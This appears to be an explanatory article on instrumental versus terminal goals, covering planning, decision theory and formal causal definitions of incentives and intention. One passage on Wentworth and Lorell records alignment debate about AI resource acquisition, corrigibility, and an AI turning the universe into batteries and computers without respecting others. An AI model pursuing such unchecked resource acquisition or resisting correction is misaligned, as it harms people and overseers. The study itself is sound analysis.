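A subgoal can greatly reduce the amount of searching a planner has to do. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences. If the planner knows a halfway state from which it can reach the goal, whatever route it took to that state, it can search separately for the five steps before it and the five steps after it. Each search covers 100,000 sequences, for a total of 200,000.

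Storing a subgoal's value saves computation only if the subgoal is worth the same however the agent gets there, a condition that failed for the pasta water. In Yudkowsky's example, someone wants to drive to the supermarket and therefore needs to get into the car. Ripping off the door with a steam shovel would get them inside, but no sensible person would do it. He calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the underlying details. When it fails, the agent should discard the stored value and compute the expected utility of the action itself.

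Instrumental values also change whenever the relevant beliefs change. Suppose the sibling comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. Swapping the probabilities gives penicillin an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so the system withholds it. The difference penicillin makes to expected utility has gone from +0.6 to −0.6, although the utility of the sister's life is still 1.

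Nobody thinks that drivers need a terminal value for opening car doors to avoid getting stuck in their cars. But according to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, people can lose sight of this in abstract discussions. They may suppose, for instance, that an agent whose only goal was to spread its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating.

### Do subgoals come with constraints?

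The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell think that a subgoal has a form of its own. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (January 2025), they imagine a baker whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who first has to go out for cocoa powder. If the oven melts while the baker is out, or if the baker smashes the eggs in the rush to the shop, there will be no cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore comes with an implicit constraint that the baker must not make the other subgoals much harder to achieve. The terminal goal of baking the cake has no such constraint, so the baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

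Suppose the baker can make a quick trip, which is certain to get the cocoa but has a 50% chance of breaking the eggs, or a careful trip, which has a 90% chance of getting the cocoa and keeps the eggs safe. Someone who cared only about cocoa would choose the quick trip, but the baker should choose the careful one because it gives a 90% chance of a cake instead of 50%.

Yudkowsky's four-part system would also choose the careful trip, without needing a constraint, because broken eggs make a cake less likely. The cake example is therefore compatible with his view. The constraint matters when the baker plans the shopping trip separately, without working out the chance of a cake for every possible trip. It gives the baker the information about the rest of the plan that "get cocoa" leaves out.

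Wentworth and Lorell then consider a restaurant chef whose terminal goal is the long-term success of the business. A customer orders a cake, so baking the cake is now only a subgoal. The chef does not know what future customers will order, so they have a reason not to waste ingredients or damage tools that any of those dishes might need. The restaurant also has other chefs, so a chef who uses some of the eggs should put the rest back where the others will expect to find them, or tell them where the eggs are. The constraints now include being predictable and keeping others informed.

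This is relevant to the expectation that advanced AI systems will acquire resources by default. A chef whose terminal goal is to bake one cake might take all the clean plates and counter space, while a chef who bakes the cake to help the restaurant would leave them available to the other cooks and might even clean an extra counter. Wentworth and Lorell think the second chef's behavior resembles "corrigibility", the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down.

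Wentworth and Lorell also ask whether an AI needs a terminal goal at all. If most goals require roughly the same resources and conditions, an AI could pursue subgoals while taking care not to spoil those conditions for anyone else. They think such an AI would be much safer than one with a terminal goal, because it would avoid interfering with people's plans, whatever those plans were.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that agents that know they share an end will coordinate whether or not their goals are instrumental. He agreed that an agent would not want its parts to resist correction, but he thought it would be harder to build an AI that still behaves like such a part once it is far more powerful than its supervisor. He predicted that an AI with no terminal goal would turn the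 universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason it would respect agents with other ends.

Wentworth replied that he meant subgoals, whereas Harms was thinking of agents within a larger agent. He pictures each subgoal as an optimisation problem with constraints, and he hopes that many different terminal goals will lead to roughly the same constraints. Converting the universe into batteries would interfere with many other goals, so the constraints would rule it out. There might still be a lot of construction, but others could easily use the results. Wentworth acknowledged that this was a "hand-wavy mental picture" without a formal definition.

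Harms found the reply helpful and restated the idea using an agent that builds factories to make paperclips. The agent could avoid ruining its own plan by checking each action against its final goal. This requires having a final goal, and it takes a lot of work if the agent pursues several subgoals at once, because it has to check combinations of actions. Alternatively, the agent could be limited to local and reversible changes, so that it can work on a factory without constantly thinking about paperclips. Wentworth agreed with this description. Harms still doubted that such constraints would work, because he thought constraints tend to be either brittle or crippling. An agent that is unsure whether an action is safe should ask the person in charge, but an agent with no final goal might not have anyone in charge.

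Another commenter suggested replacing the constraints with prices. An AI that could not plan every movement of every robot together might set internal prices for things like iron ore and robot-hours, and charge each part of its plan for what it used. In the cake example, the eggs would have a price of 1, because the baker loses the whole cake without them. The quick trip would gain 1 for the cocoa and lose 0.5 for the risk to the eggs, leaving a net value of 0.5, which equals its chance of producing a cake. Harms thought prices would be less useful for things like damage to a reputation, which can be very hard to calculate. Wentworth said that he did not expect hard constraints either, and that the price version expressed the same idea.

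Another objection is that a strict rule against making other subgoals harder would forbid closing a restaurant for a necessary renovation, because no chef could cook there for a while, even if the restaurant could serve more customers afterward. A further objection is that the constraints may protect only those whose needs resemble the agent's own, just as a chef's constraints do very little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches, in which case people would be safe only if their needs resembled the agent's.

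The claim that subgoals carry constraints is much better supported than the claim that an AI could manage with such subgoals alone. The first follows from ordinary planning whenever the steps of a plan can interfere with one another, but the second depends on Wentworth and Lorell's hope that different goals lead to much the same constraints. They propose to study this by dividing optimisation problems into parts and working out which constraints each part needs. They also suggest training an AI to work on shared tasks alongside many copies of itself.

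### Is there a sharp line between subgoals and terminal goals?

Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Lorell all assume that an agent's terminal goals differ clearly from its subgoals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts this, and compares goals to genes. A plant's genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change, because they came first and so many later genes depend on them that evolution cannot easily replace them. Someone who tried to divide the plant's genes into terminal ones, which it exists to pass on, and instrumental ones, which help it to do so, would think the chlorophyll genes were terminal, because they stay nearly the same while other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

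Ngo thinks human values develop in the same way. People start with a few values and find strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become fixed and give rise to further strategies. One could describe the result in terms of which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

One reply is that many people do a job for years without coming to love it. Another is that people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, although it never served any other purpose. A third reply defends the distinction by appealing to belief. Someone who eats spinach only because they think it is healthy might stop if they learn that it isn't, while someone who likes the taste doesn't need a belief about health. If the belief is mistaken, the goal of eating spinach is mistaken too, but liking the taste cannot be mistaken in that way.

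The spinach argument gives a usable test, but many goals would only partly pass it. A person who has eaten spinach for its health benefits for twenty years may also have come to enjoy it. On hearing the news, that person would eat less spinach but wouldn't give it up. The test still separates the two reasons for eating spinach, even when one person has both. Ngo's doubt therefore seems stronger as a description of how people's goals develop than as an objection to the definition of a subgoal.

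One reply to Ngo proposes to speak of "managed" and "unmanaged" goals instead. A goal is managed if another process can limit, change or switch it off, and unmanaged if no other process can. Suppose a person wants caffeine and decides on coffee, and part of the person's mind sets about getting some. If the coffee machine is broken and the person settles for tea, that part should stop pursuing coffee rather than send the person to a café. The proposal treats the distinction as a matter of degree, although most goals seem to lie towards one end or the other.

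Whether a goal is managed depends on who or what controls it, not on the agent's beliefs. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the lower policy's waypoint is a managed goal because the upper policy can replace it, but the waypoint doesn't have to be a subgoal under the belief-based definition.

Some commenters doubt that the coffee example fits human minds. One, who worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for about two decades, thinks people mostly have a single planning process that takes up different goals in turn. Goals compete for use of this process, but they don't have separate planners working against one another. The commenter acknowledges that all the evidence for this view is indirect. If the view is right, giving up on the coffee only requires the planner to turn to another goal.

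### Agents with limited computing power

With enough computing power, Yudkowsky's ideal agent could calculate the expected value of every action directly and would not need subgoals. A limited agent has to store them. Yudkowsky mentions the chess program Deep Blue, which relied on calculating enormous numbers of moves. It could not follow most positions to the end of the game, so it also judged them by features such as the number of pieces left, even though pieces matter only as a means of winning.

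If a limited agent considers 1,000 plans, it can save effort by comparing them with simple local rules and then tracing only the best one all the way to the terminal goal. For example, if a pan of salted pasta water is closer than the tap, pouring it might look like the best way to make the soil moist. The robot would reject this plan in the final check if its model includes the effect of salt on plants.

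The agent also has to decide how much checking an action needs. Pushing a refrigerator out of a third-storey window needs more checking than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI that checked both equally briefly could hurt somebody on the pavement, even if it wanted to avoid harming people and knew how heavy objects fall. It might also miss a serious effect of a million small actions, none of which seems worth checking. Yudkowsky therefore expects a limited agent to make mistakes with its subgoals in unusual situations, and to make fewer as it becomes more intelligent.

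If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a limited agent should be careful even about things it isn't thinking about. A robot that keeps its soil fit for future use would avoid the pasta water without calculating what salt does to this plant. It would also miss some good plans, such as repotting the plant, if they temporarily made other tasks harder. An agent with a terminal goal would no longer need the constraints if it had unlimited computing power, because its calculations would already include the damage. An agent without one would need them however powerful it became, because it would have no final goal to check its actions against.

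Ngo's account suggests that a limited agent's subgoals will become harder to replace as other plans depend on them. Suppose the robot has built its whole routine around moist soil, with a water tank, sensors and a weekly schedule. If it learns of a better way to keep plants healthy, it has to rework all of these. Ngo also thinks that an agent cannot create a new goal without making it terminal in some sense, just as a company cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. A critic replied that an agent has no reason to create such goals when it can work out its actions directly from the goals it already has. Another suggested that more rational agents would prevent their subgoals from gaining this kind of influence, and that the traditional picture may therefore describe future minds better than present ones.

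Under the proposal about managed goals, a limited agent that hands work to separate processes must also spend effort controlling them. Tight control has a drawback, because a rule that blocks a few harmful options usually blocks many useful ones too. For example, if the robot's watering process could never consider leaving the soil dry, it couldn't care for a cactus, which needs dry soil between waterings.

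## What kind of help must the agent believe in?

A subgoal can help achieve its parent goal in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists four. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, and registering for a conference fulfils a precondition for attending it. Vaccination prevents a disease that might have kept a pupil from finishing the school year, and playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. A means can also be necessary for its end, sufficient for it, or neither but still make it more likely.

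### Necessary and sufficient means

Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2006), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, define these terms in a logic of actions that computer scientists use to reason about programs. In this logic, an action leads from the present state of the world to one or more possible next states. If α is an action and φ is the end, the definitions are:

| Kind of means | In words | In symbols |
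|---|---|---|
| Weakly sufficient | α might bring about φ | ⟨α⟩φ |
| Strongly sufficient | the agent can do α, and every possible outcome of α includes φ | [α]φ ∧ ⟨α⟩⊤ |
| Necessary | φ is attainable, and every way of attaining it involves α | |

The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, so ⟨α⟩⊤ means only that the agent can do α. Without this clause, an impossible action would count as a sufficient means to every end, because it has no outcome in which the end fails to occur.

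The main example is a race that begins when a starting pistol goes off. The pistol is empty at first, and it sometimes misfires. Loading it and then pulling the trigger is weakly sufficient for starting the race, but nothing is strongly sufficient because of the misfires. Loading and pulling the trigger are both necessary, but doing both is not enough, since a starter who unloads the pistol in between cannot start the race.

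The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose work Hughes and colleagues build on, discussed a man who wants to make a hut habitable and believes that he must heat it to do so. Von Wright thought that the man will necessarily act. If he doesn't, either he did not really want a habitable hut or he did not think that heating was necessary. An agent does not have to take a means that they believe is sufficient but not necessary. Somebody who intends to go to Alaska and knows that flying would get them there can reasonably refuse to fly if they believe that going by sea is cheaper.

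For the plant-care robot, watering is both necessary and strongly sufficient if the plant needs moist soil. If the plant will thrive with or without water, watering is not necessary, and if it will die either way, no action is a means to its health. The robot doesn't know which kind of plant it has, so it can conclude only that watering might end with a healthy plant and that doing nothing might too. Both are therefore weakly sufficient, and the definitions give no way to rank an 80% chance of a healthy plant above a 30% chance.

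The definitions also count irrelevant actions as means, as Sven Ove Hansson pointed out. Pulling the trigger is strongly sufficient for 1 + 1 to equal 2, which will be true whatever the starter does. Hughes and colleagues consider adding the condition that some other action might fail to bring about the end. This excludes the arithmetic example and watering a plant that would thrive anyway. But suppose somebody flips a light switch 30 times just before dawn. The sun will have risen by the time they finish, but it would still be dark after a single flip. The 30 flips therefore pass the test as a means to daylight. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the comparison should be with an action that takes about as long. An agent with a causal model has a simpler test, because in its model the number of flips doesn't affect the sunrise.

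Something can be unavoidable on the way to a goal and still be only a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she cannot do so without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, because she will remove the tooth whether or not she intends the pain. The definition of a necessary means would nevertheless include the pain, because Hughes and colleagues treat passing through a state as a kind of action, and every route to removing the tooth passes through pain. The pain is not a subgoal, because it contributes nothing to the removal, which would go just as well if the dentist could numb the gum.

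### Raising the probability

A step can be necessary for a goal and still barely raise the chance of reaching it. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He cannot review it without accepting, but he will probably never write the review even if he accepts. Professor Dispatch has the same invitation and would very likely write the review after accepting. With invented numbers, accepting raises the probability of a review from 0 to 0.05 for Procrastinate and from 0 to 0.90 for Dispatch. If a review has a value of 1 and accepting has a value of −0.10, only Dispatch has an expected gain from accepting.

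Benjamin Kiesewetter objects to the conclusion that Procrastinate ought to decline. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do. This is a serious objection to a theory of what people ought to do, but it matters less for which subgoals Procrastinate has, because those depend on what he expects of himself. If he wrongly believes that he will write the review this time, accepting can be a subgoal for him just as it is for Dispatch.

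A cause may also leave the probability of its effect unchanged. A doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which would relieve the patient's pain by itself. If the doctor added Drug 2, it would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would relieve the pain instead. Drug 2 would be part of the cause of the relief, but the doctor has nothing to gain from giving it, even if it is free. Requiring a subgoal to make its parent goal more likely rules out Drug 2. If a subgoal only has to be a believed cause, Drug 2 qualifies unless something like Hobbs and Gordon's default clause excludes it.

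### Preconditions, obstacles and parts

Hughes and colleagues reserve the word "means" for actions. They call a loaded pistol an "intermediate end", a condition the agent brings about so that a later action will work. Moist soil is also an intermediate end, and watering is the means to it.

An intermediate end can be useless if the agent reaches it in the wrong way, such as by moistening soil with salty pasta water. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a suitor who hopes a woman will marry him if he has money, and plans to get it by robbing her.

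The difference between preconditions and other means may not matter much. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, notes that to travel to Oxford he must first stop writing, get out of his chair and put on his shoes. These are preconditions, whereas filling the car with petrol or buying a train ticket would be means. He calls them all "facilitating steps". In his view, someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would get them there, but only one. Filling the car is useful if the plan is to drive, but not if it is to take the train.

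Raz is writing about the reasons people have, whether or not they recognise them. He thinks that if a strike has stopped all flights to Easter Island, a man who should visit his grandmother there today has no reason to buy a ticket. Buying one could still be the man's subgoal, like the drive to the closed store.

Vaccination helps a pupil finish the school year by removing a possible obstacle. An agent that compares probabilities can treat this like anything else that makes finishing more likely. Under Hobbs and Gordon's axioms, vaccination would count as a subgoal if the agent regards staying well as an enabling condition. A simple STRIPS-type planner would leave it out, because the pupil is healthy now and no step in the plan makes her ill.

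Parts and wholes are harder to classify. Raz regards flicking a switch as part of turning on the light, much as Hobbs and Gordon regard flying to Toronto as going there. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses flicking a switch as its example of a cause. These descriptions are compatible because flicking the switch is part of the act of turning on the light and also causes a state, the room being lit. Similarly, flying to Toronto amounts to going there and causes the traveller to be there.

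Describing the goal as a state can therefore often turn a constitutive means into a causal one. This does not work for a pianist whose goal is simply to play the sonata, since each measure is part of what the pianist wants. Playing a measure still depends on the belief that it belongs to the sonata. A pianist who learned that it came from a different piece would leave it out.

The table below compares three definitions. The last column shows whether the agent's plan has a higher expected value with the means than without it.

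| Kind of help | Example | Hobbs and Gordon | Hughes and colleagues | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary means | heating the hut | yes | yes | yes, if success is likely enough |
| Sufficient means | flying to Alaska | by default | yes | yes, unless another route is better |
| Raising the probability | watering the plant | doubtful at low probabilities | yes, but without degrees | yes |
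| Enabling condition | being registered for a conference | yes | as an intermediate end | yes |
| Removing an obstacle | vaccination | if staying well is an enabling condition | yes, but without degrees | yes |
| Constituting the end | flying to Toronto | no | left to later work | yes |

Expected value gives the most usable answers, provided that the agent computes it from the right probabilities.

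### The smoking lesion

An action can be a sign that a goal will come about even if the action does nothing to cause it. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. According to LessWrong, smoking and cancer have no further correlation once one knows whether a person has the lesion. The philosopher Reuben Stern uses the name "Big Tobacco's Dream" for a similar world in which a gene explains the whole correlation.

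Suppose that half of all people have the lesion. Of the people with it, 90% smoke and 60% get cancer, and of the people without it, 10% smoke and 10% get cancer. These invented figures give the following numbers for 1,000 people:

| | Smokers | Smokers without cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 450 | 180 | 50 | 20 |
| Without the lesion | 50 | 45 | 450 | 405 |
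| Total | 500 | 225 (45%) | 500 | 425 (85%) |

A woman who does not know whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Staying free of cancer is worth 1 to her, and the pleasure of smoking is worth 0.05. If she uses conditional probabilities, abstaining is worth 0.85 and smoking is worth 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, so she abstains.

An intervention on smoking leaves the lesion as it was. Her chance of having it is 50% whatever she does, so her chance of staying free of cancer is

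0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

whether she smokes or not. Abstaining now has a value of 0.65 and smoking has a value of 0.70, so she smokes. Abstaining is a subgoal of staying healthy if "help" means a higher conditional probability. If "help" means a higher probability under intervention, abstaining does nothing for her health and costs her the pleasure of smoking.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

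The two calculations correspond to two theories of rational choice. Both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they compute it from different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability of each outcome given the act, and causal decision theory uses the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent performed the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981) argue in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. They call the evidential quantity "value" and the causal one "utility". Value measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and utility measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

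Causal decision theory allows for constitutive help as well as causal help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports Brian Hedden's point that the theory favours options that would have good outcomes, which is slightly different from favouring options with good effects. The test is therefore what would happen if the agent took the option. If a traveller flew to Toronto, they would go to Toronto, even though flying there is a way of going there rather than a cause of it. Abstaining does not count as help in the lesion case, because the woman's chance of cancer would be the same if she smoked.

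Evidential theorists have a good reply to the lesion case, known as the tickle defence. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably does so by giving them a desire to smoke, and a woman who feels this desire already has the evidence of a lesion that smoking would give her. Suppose instead that 90% of people with a craving have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it. Then someone with the craving has a 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 45% chance of avoiding cancer whether she smokes or abstains. Abstaining has a value of 0.45 and smoking 0.50, so evidential decision theory also recommends smoking.

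David Lewis and John Pollock replied that some agents do not know their own desires, or do not act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should give such agents good advice too. Howard Sobel thought that even when the tickle defence gives the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason. The defence also works only if the craving accounts for the whole correlation between choice and lesion. *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, by Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, and Elliott Sober, defends evidential decision theory without assuming that a common cause makes its effects independent in this way.

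Another argument for the evidential side is that it doesn't need the notion of a cause. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers often regard causal influence as ill-defined. This is an advantage in theory, but it gives little reason to ignore causes when an agent already has a model of them.

Causal decision theory has difficult cases of its own. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* discusses a modified example in which a gene makes people smoke and also makes smoking cause cancer in them. If the gene is rare, a woman who likes smoking can reason that she probably doesn't have it and that smoking is therefore safe. But once she decides to smoke, she has strong evidence that she has the gene and that smoking will harm her. Abstaining may therefore not look like a subgoal until she chooses to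 smoke.

### Newcomb's problem

Evidential theorists' strongest case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

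If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential calculation, which uses conditional probabilities, gives an expected $900,000 for taking one box (0.9 × $1,000,000) and $101,000 for taking both (0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000). A calculation that treats the choice as an intervention holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, so taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, however likely the million is to be there. Leaving the $1,000 behind is therefore a subgoal of getting the million only on the evidential calculation.

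The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up much richer. The tickle defence helps evidential theorists less here, because it would lead them to take both boxes, and it may fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that everyone who took one box would have had another $1,000 by taking both. They can also accept that an agent who expects to face the problem should become someone who takes one box. Doing so before the prediction helps cause the million to be there, so it is a subgoal even on the causal calculation.

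The two sides agree about what causes what but disagree about what to choose. Someone can take one box without believing that leaving the $1,000 will put a million dollars in the other. Keeping "subgoal" for cases where the agent believes that acting would make the parent goal more likely is therefore clearer, as is saying that an evidential agent sometimes also pursues good signs. An observer who assumed that every agent reasoned causally would still mispredict an evidential agent.

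### Finding something out

Hobbs and Gordon define a "knowledge goal" as a goal of knowing something, and they consider such goals important because most actions require some knowledge. Knowledge usually helps by improving a later choice. Suppose that the plant-care robot's pot has a label saying which of the three kinds of plant it contains. Without reading the label, the robot waters and expects 0.75. If it reads the label first, it can choose separately for each kind:

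| Label | Believed share | Best choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrives anyway | 30% | leave it alone | 1 |
| Needs moist soil | 50% | water it | 0.95 |
| Dies anyway | 20% | leave it alone | 0 |

The expected value is now 0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.775. The value of the information is the difference, 0.025, so the robot should read the label if the effort of reading it lowers the expected value by less than that. However, the plant's chance of being healthy is still 80%, because the label only saves the robot from watering in the half of cases where watering makes no difference. Reading it is therefore a subgoal of avoiding wasted effort and doesn't improve the plant's health.

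That changes if the plants that die anyway are replaced by cactuses that stay healthy in dry soil and die in moist soil. Without the label, the robot still waters the plant and expects 0.75, since leaving it alone would be worth 0.50. With the label, the robot expects 0.30 + 0.475 + 0.20 = 0.975. The information is now worth 0.225, of which 0.20 comes from saving the cactuses.

In general, if *k* is what the agent might learn and *a* is an action, the value of learning *k* before acting is

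Σ *P*(*k*) × maxₐ *EU*(*a* | *k*) − maxₐ *EU*(*a*).

This is above zero only if some possible answer would change the agent's choice. In the original example, the label would be worthless if the robot could water every plant without losing anything.

Neither reading the label nor painting a different word on it would directly affect the plant. Reading the label affects the plant only through the robot's decision about watering. If a test held this decision fixed, reading the label would appear not to help, so a definition of a subgoal has to let the agent's later choices respond to what it learns.

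The two decision theories also differ on the value of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2024 paper by Nielsen shows that only causal decision theory respects it. In the smoking lesion case, suppose the woman could take a free test for the lesion, and that her willingness to take it is no evidence of whether she has it. She would smoke after either result, because abstaining would no longer be evidence that she lacks the lesion. Taking the test therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.70. On the evidential calculation, refusing the test and abstaining is worth 0.85, so she should give up as much as 0.15 to avoid the test. On the causal calculation, she expects 0.70 with or without the test, so she has no reason to give up anything to avoid it. The tickle defence would remove this difference if she knew about her craving, since she would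 then learn nothing new from abstaining.

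## How can subgoals be defined in a causal model of a decision?

The plant-care robot expects 0.75 from watering, but that number does not show which effects of watering are subgoals and which are side effects. Watering moistens the soil, and it may also wet the floor. One way to tell them apart is to take a causal model of the decision, separate one effect from the agent's choice, and work out what difference that makes to the agent. Researchers have turned this idea into several formal definitions, which disagree in some cases.

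### Structural causal influence models

A structural causal influence model is a causal model with a decision in it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduces it by combining two older tools, equation-based causal models and influence diagrams. An influence diagram charts a decision and its consequences. In the combined model, chance variables describe the environment, a decision variable represents the agent's choice, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of the utility variables.

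Every chance or utility variable has a structural function, which computes the variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and from a random factor outside the model. The decision has the agent's policy in place of a structural function. An arrow into the decision is called an "information link" and shows what the agent can observe before it chooses.

Suppose that the plant-care robot always spills a little water on the floor and does not mind. Its model then has six variables:

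| Variable | Type | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| Watering | decision | the robot's policy |
| Soil | chance | moist if the robot waters, otherwise dry |
| Floor | chance | wet if the robot waters, otherwise dry |
| Plant | chance | healthy or dead, depending on the soil and the kind of plant |
| Value of the plant | utility | 1 if healthy, 0 if dead |
| Cost of watering | utility | −0.05 if the robot waters, otherwise 0 |

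The kind of plant is the only random factor that matters here. A "setting" assigns a value to every random factor, so this example has three settings: the plant thrives anyway (30%), needs moist soil (50%) or dies anyway (20%). A setting and a policy together determine the value of every variable. If the robot could read a label on the pot, the model would include an information link from the label to the decision, and a policy could be "water only if the label lists the plant as needing moist soil".

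### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, defines an "instrumental control incentive", which establishes whether an agent can influence its utility by way of a given variable. As Ward and colleagues explain the idea, one imagines that the agent could choose its effect on that variable separately from all its other effects, and asks whether the choice would matter. Formally, there is a control incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some decision *d* such that

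E[*U* under π*] ≠ E[*U* under π*, with *X* as it would be under *d*],

where *U* is the agent's total utility.

The robot's optimal policy is to water, which has an expected value of 0.75. If it watered but the soil stayed as dry as it would have been without watering, the robot would lose 0.05 for watering and gain nothing, so the expected value would be 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Because the two values differ, there is a control incentive on the soil. If the robot watered and the floor stayed dry, the expected value would still be 0.75, so there is no control incentive on the floor.

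A control incentive is not quite the same as a subgoal. If watering reduces utility by 0.60, the robot's best policy is to leave the plant alone, with an expected utility of 0.30. Its expected utility would be 0.80 if the soil were moist without watering, so there is still a control incentive on the soil, even though the robot lets it stay dry. The incentive means that the soil would be worth controlling, but not that the robot tries to control it. The ≠ sign also doesn't specify which state of the soil the robot would prefer.

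The definition excludes things the agent cannot change. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, an earlier proposal by Everitt and colleagues had the shortcoming of including events the agent could not feasibly achieve. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, the man with the sprinkler, who would like to control the weather but has no control incentive on it, because nothing he decides will influence it.

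### Intending to affect something

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose a definition of intention meant to help judge moral responsibility, including that of AI systems. They start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had they been unable to affect that outcome by acting. They describe the agent by its utilities and by the probabilities it assigns to different causal models and settings, so the agent can be unsure what causes what.

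The simple version of the test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason for an action. Suppose a murderer plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the simple test wrongly implies that he intends neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables. An agent intends to affect the variables *O* by doing *a* if *O* is part of some set *O*′ that meets two conditions:

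1. If *O*′ were certain to turn out as it would under *a*, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent as *a* actually is.
2. No smaller part of *O*′ passes the same test.

The murderer intends both deaths because he would have no reason to plant the bomb if both were certain, but would still have a reason if only one were. If he instead gained 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, making Rufus's death certain would be enough to remove his reason. The second condition therefore excludes Sibella's death as a side effect.

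Which effects an agent intends also depends on the alternatives considered, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the "reference set". In one of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. The money is worth 5 to him, her admiration 3, and the effort of working −1, for a total of 7. Compared with having no job, he intends both effects, because without working he would need both the money and the admiration (8) to match 7, and either alone (5 or 3) would be too little. Suppose the alternative is instead another job that also pays $1,000 but pleases his parents, which is worth 2. If his girlfriend were sure to be impressed either way, that job would give him 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9, which is more than 7, so compared with this alternative he took the first job only to impress her.

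Comparing the chosen action with every alternative can leave out something the agent clearly cares about. Suppose a philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1 and can fund either five schools and four clinics or two schools and five clinics, at a cost of 1 either way. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8. If five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools pass the test alone, and he appears not to intend to help the clinics. Comparing the first programme only with doing nothing avoids this problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner often favour such a default action, but accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

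Intending to affect a variable does not settle which value the agent wants it to have. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but certainly does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition. An agent intends to *bring about* a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable, believes that its action could produce that outcome, and expects at least as much utility from it as from any other outcome it considers possible. (The formula for the last condition has the same outcome on both sides of the inequality, but the explanation beneath it makes the meaning clear.)

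The definition doesn't always match ordinary usage when success is unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5 million but does not "intend" to. Likewise, if only 10% of plants needed moist soil, we would say that the robot intends to moisten the soil and hopes to save the plant.

Ward and colleagues, who call the first notion "intention to influence", find two faults in the definition of bringing something about. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. The user usually watches only what they like or find addictive, but sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot cause. By the definition, the algorithm still intends the user to "watch" while asleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible. The definition also implies that it doesn't intend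 the user to watch while awake, although this is the reason for its recommendations.

### Guaranteeing an outcome in some settings only

To avoid these faults, Ward and colleagues fix outcomes only in selected settings. They show why with the example of a spy who sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. The minefield lies to the east in some settings and to the west in others, and the spy intends the submarines to go whichever way it lies. In some settings, the signal may never arrive and a submarine may enter the minefield by chance. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it.

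Their Definition 6 applies to an agent that follows a policy π in its subjective model. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables *O* in a setting *e* if these conditions hold:

1. *O* is part of a set of variables *Y*. Each variable in *Y* has its own list of settings, and *e* is on the list of every variable in *O*.
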